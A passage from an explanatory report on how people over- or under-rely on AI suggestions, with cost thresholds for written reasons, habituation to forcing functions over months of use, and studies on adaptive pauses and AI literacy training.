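Retrieved passages reduce over-reliance by about 7 points and increase under-reliance by about the same amount. When 30% of answers are wrong, and leaving aside the time the passages save, they are better than the full article only if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. When only 5% are wrong, it has to do about 18 times as much harm, because there are many more correct answers to reject.

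Model-written explanations become more attractive as errors become rarer. If 5% of the answers were wrong and people behaved as they did in the experiment, about 95% of their judgements would be correct with the explanations and 90% with the full article. However, people given the explanations would still accept 60% of the errors, which may be acceptable for a reading list but not for a table of drug doses.

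The main drawback of written reasons is the time they take. Three extra minutes for eight suggestions is about 22 seconds each, or 37 cents at $60 an hour. If half of the suggestions are flawed, writing reasons is worthwhile when accepting a flawed one costs more than about $3. If 5% are flawed, the threshold is about $31. A wrong figure in a $20,000 funding request could easily cost more than $31, but an awkward phrase would not.

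These calculations assume that people catch the same share of errors when errors are rare, which may be too optimistic.

### When the step becomes routine

Users who have to write a reason for every suggestion might develop a habit of thinking critically, as Tao and colleagues hope, or they might start typing a stock reply such as "looks good." Tao and colleagues' experiment took place in a single class. Participants in the experiments on meals and conservation articles took about 15 to 17 minutes on average, and Ghosh and colleagues' sessions lasted about an hour. These experiments are too short to show which habit develops over months of use.

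The sessions themselves provide some evidence, but it is mixed. Some students in Tao and colleagues' study were already repeating the same reason within a set of eight decisions. Participants in Ghosh and colleagues' study examined the assumptions behind several steps on average, although they had to examine only one. But they could earn a bonus for good feedback, which few people can at work.

Research on AI advice more generally has given little attention to long-term effects. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials in which people made decisions with help from an algorithm. Only 51 of them (about 19%) dealt with the possibility that people's behavior changes with repeated use. One such change is *alert fatigue*, in which people start to ignore warnings after seeing too many.

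Wang and Baiocchi define a *habituation effect* as the difference, at a given time, between people who have used something all along and people using it for the first time. The same measure can also be applied to a forcing function, such as a requirement to give reasons. Suppose that, after several months, people who have never had to give reasons accept 65% of flawed suggestions, people giving reasons for the first time accept 41%, and people who have given reasons for months accept 58%. The immediate effect is a drop of 24 points, the habituation effect is a rise of 17, and the lasting benefit is only 7 points.

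Researchers could measure this by randomly assigning people to always use the step, never use it, or start or stop using it at different times. Those who stop would show whether the step had taught them to check without it.

Using a forcing function less often might keep it from becoming routine. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a system that made people pause only when their trust in the AI was high. The pauses reduced inappropriate reliance and improved final decisions. When trust was low, the system displayed "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before giving its advice, but the delay didn't stop people from rejecting good advice. A writing tool could ask for a reason only when a suggestion adds a number or a citation. The coordinator would then have had to explain the 40%, but not a change in tone.

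Training doesn't require a special interface. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students trained in AI literacy were about 16 percentage points less likely than other students to accept prompts the researchers suggested for a science task. The difference was mostly in vague prompts, and when trained students accepted one, they asked follow-up questions more often. They also judged the AI's answers more accurately, particularly when the prompts were well specified.
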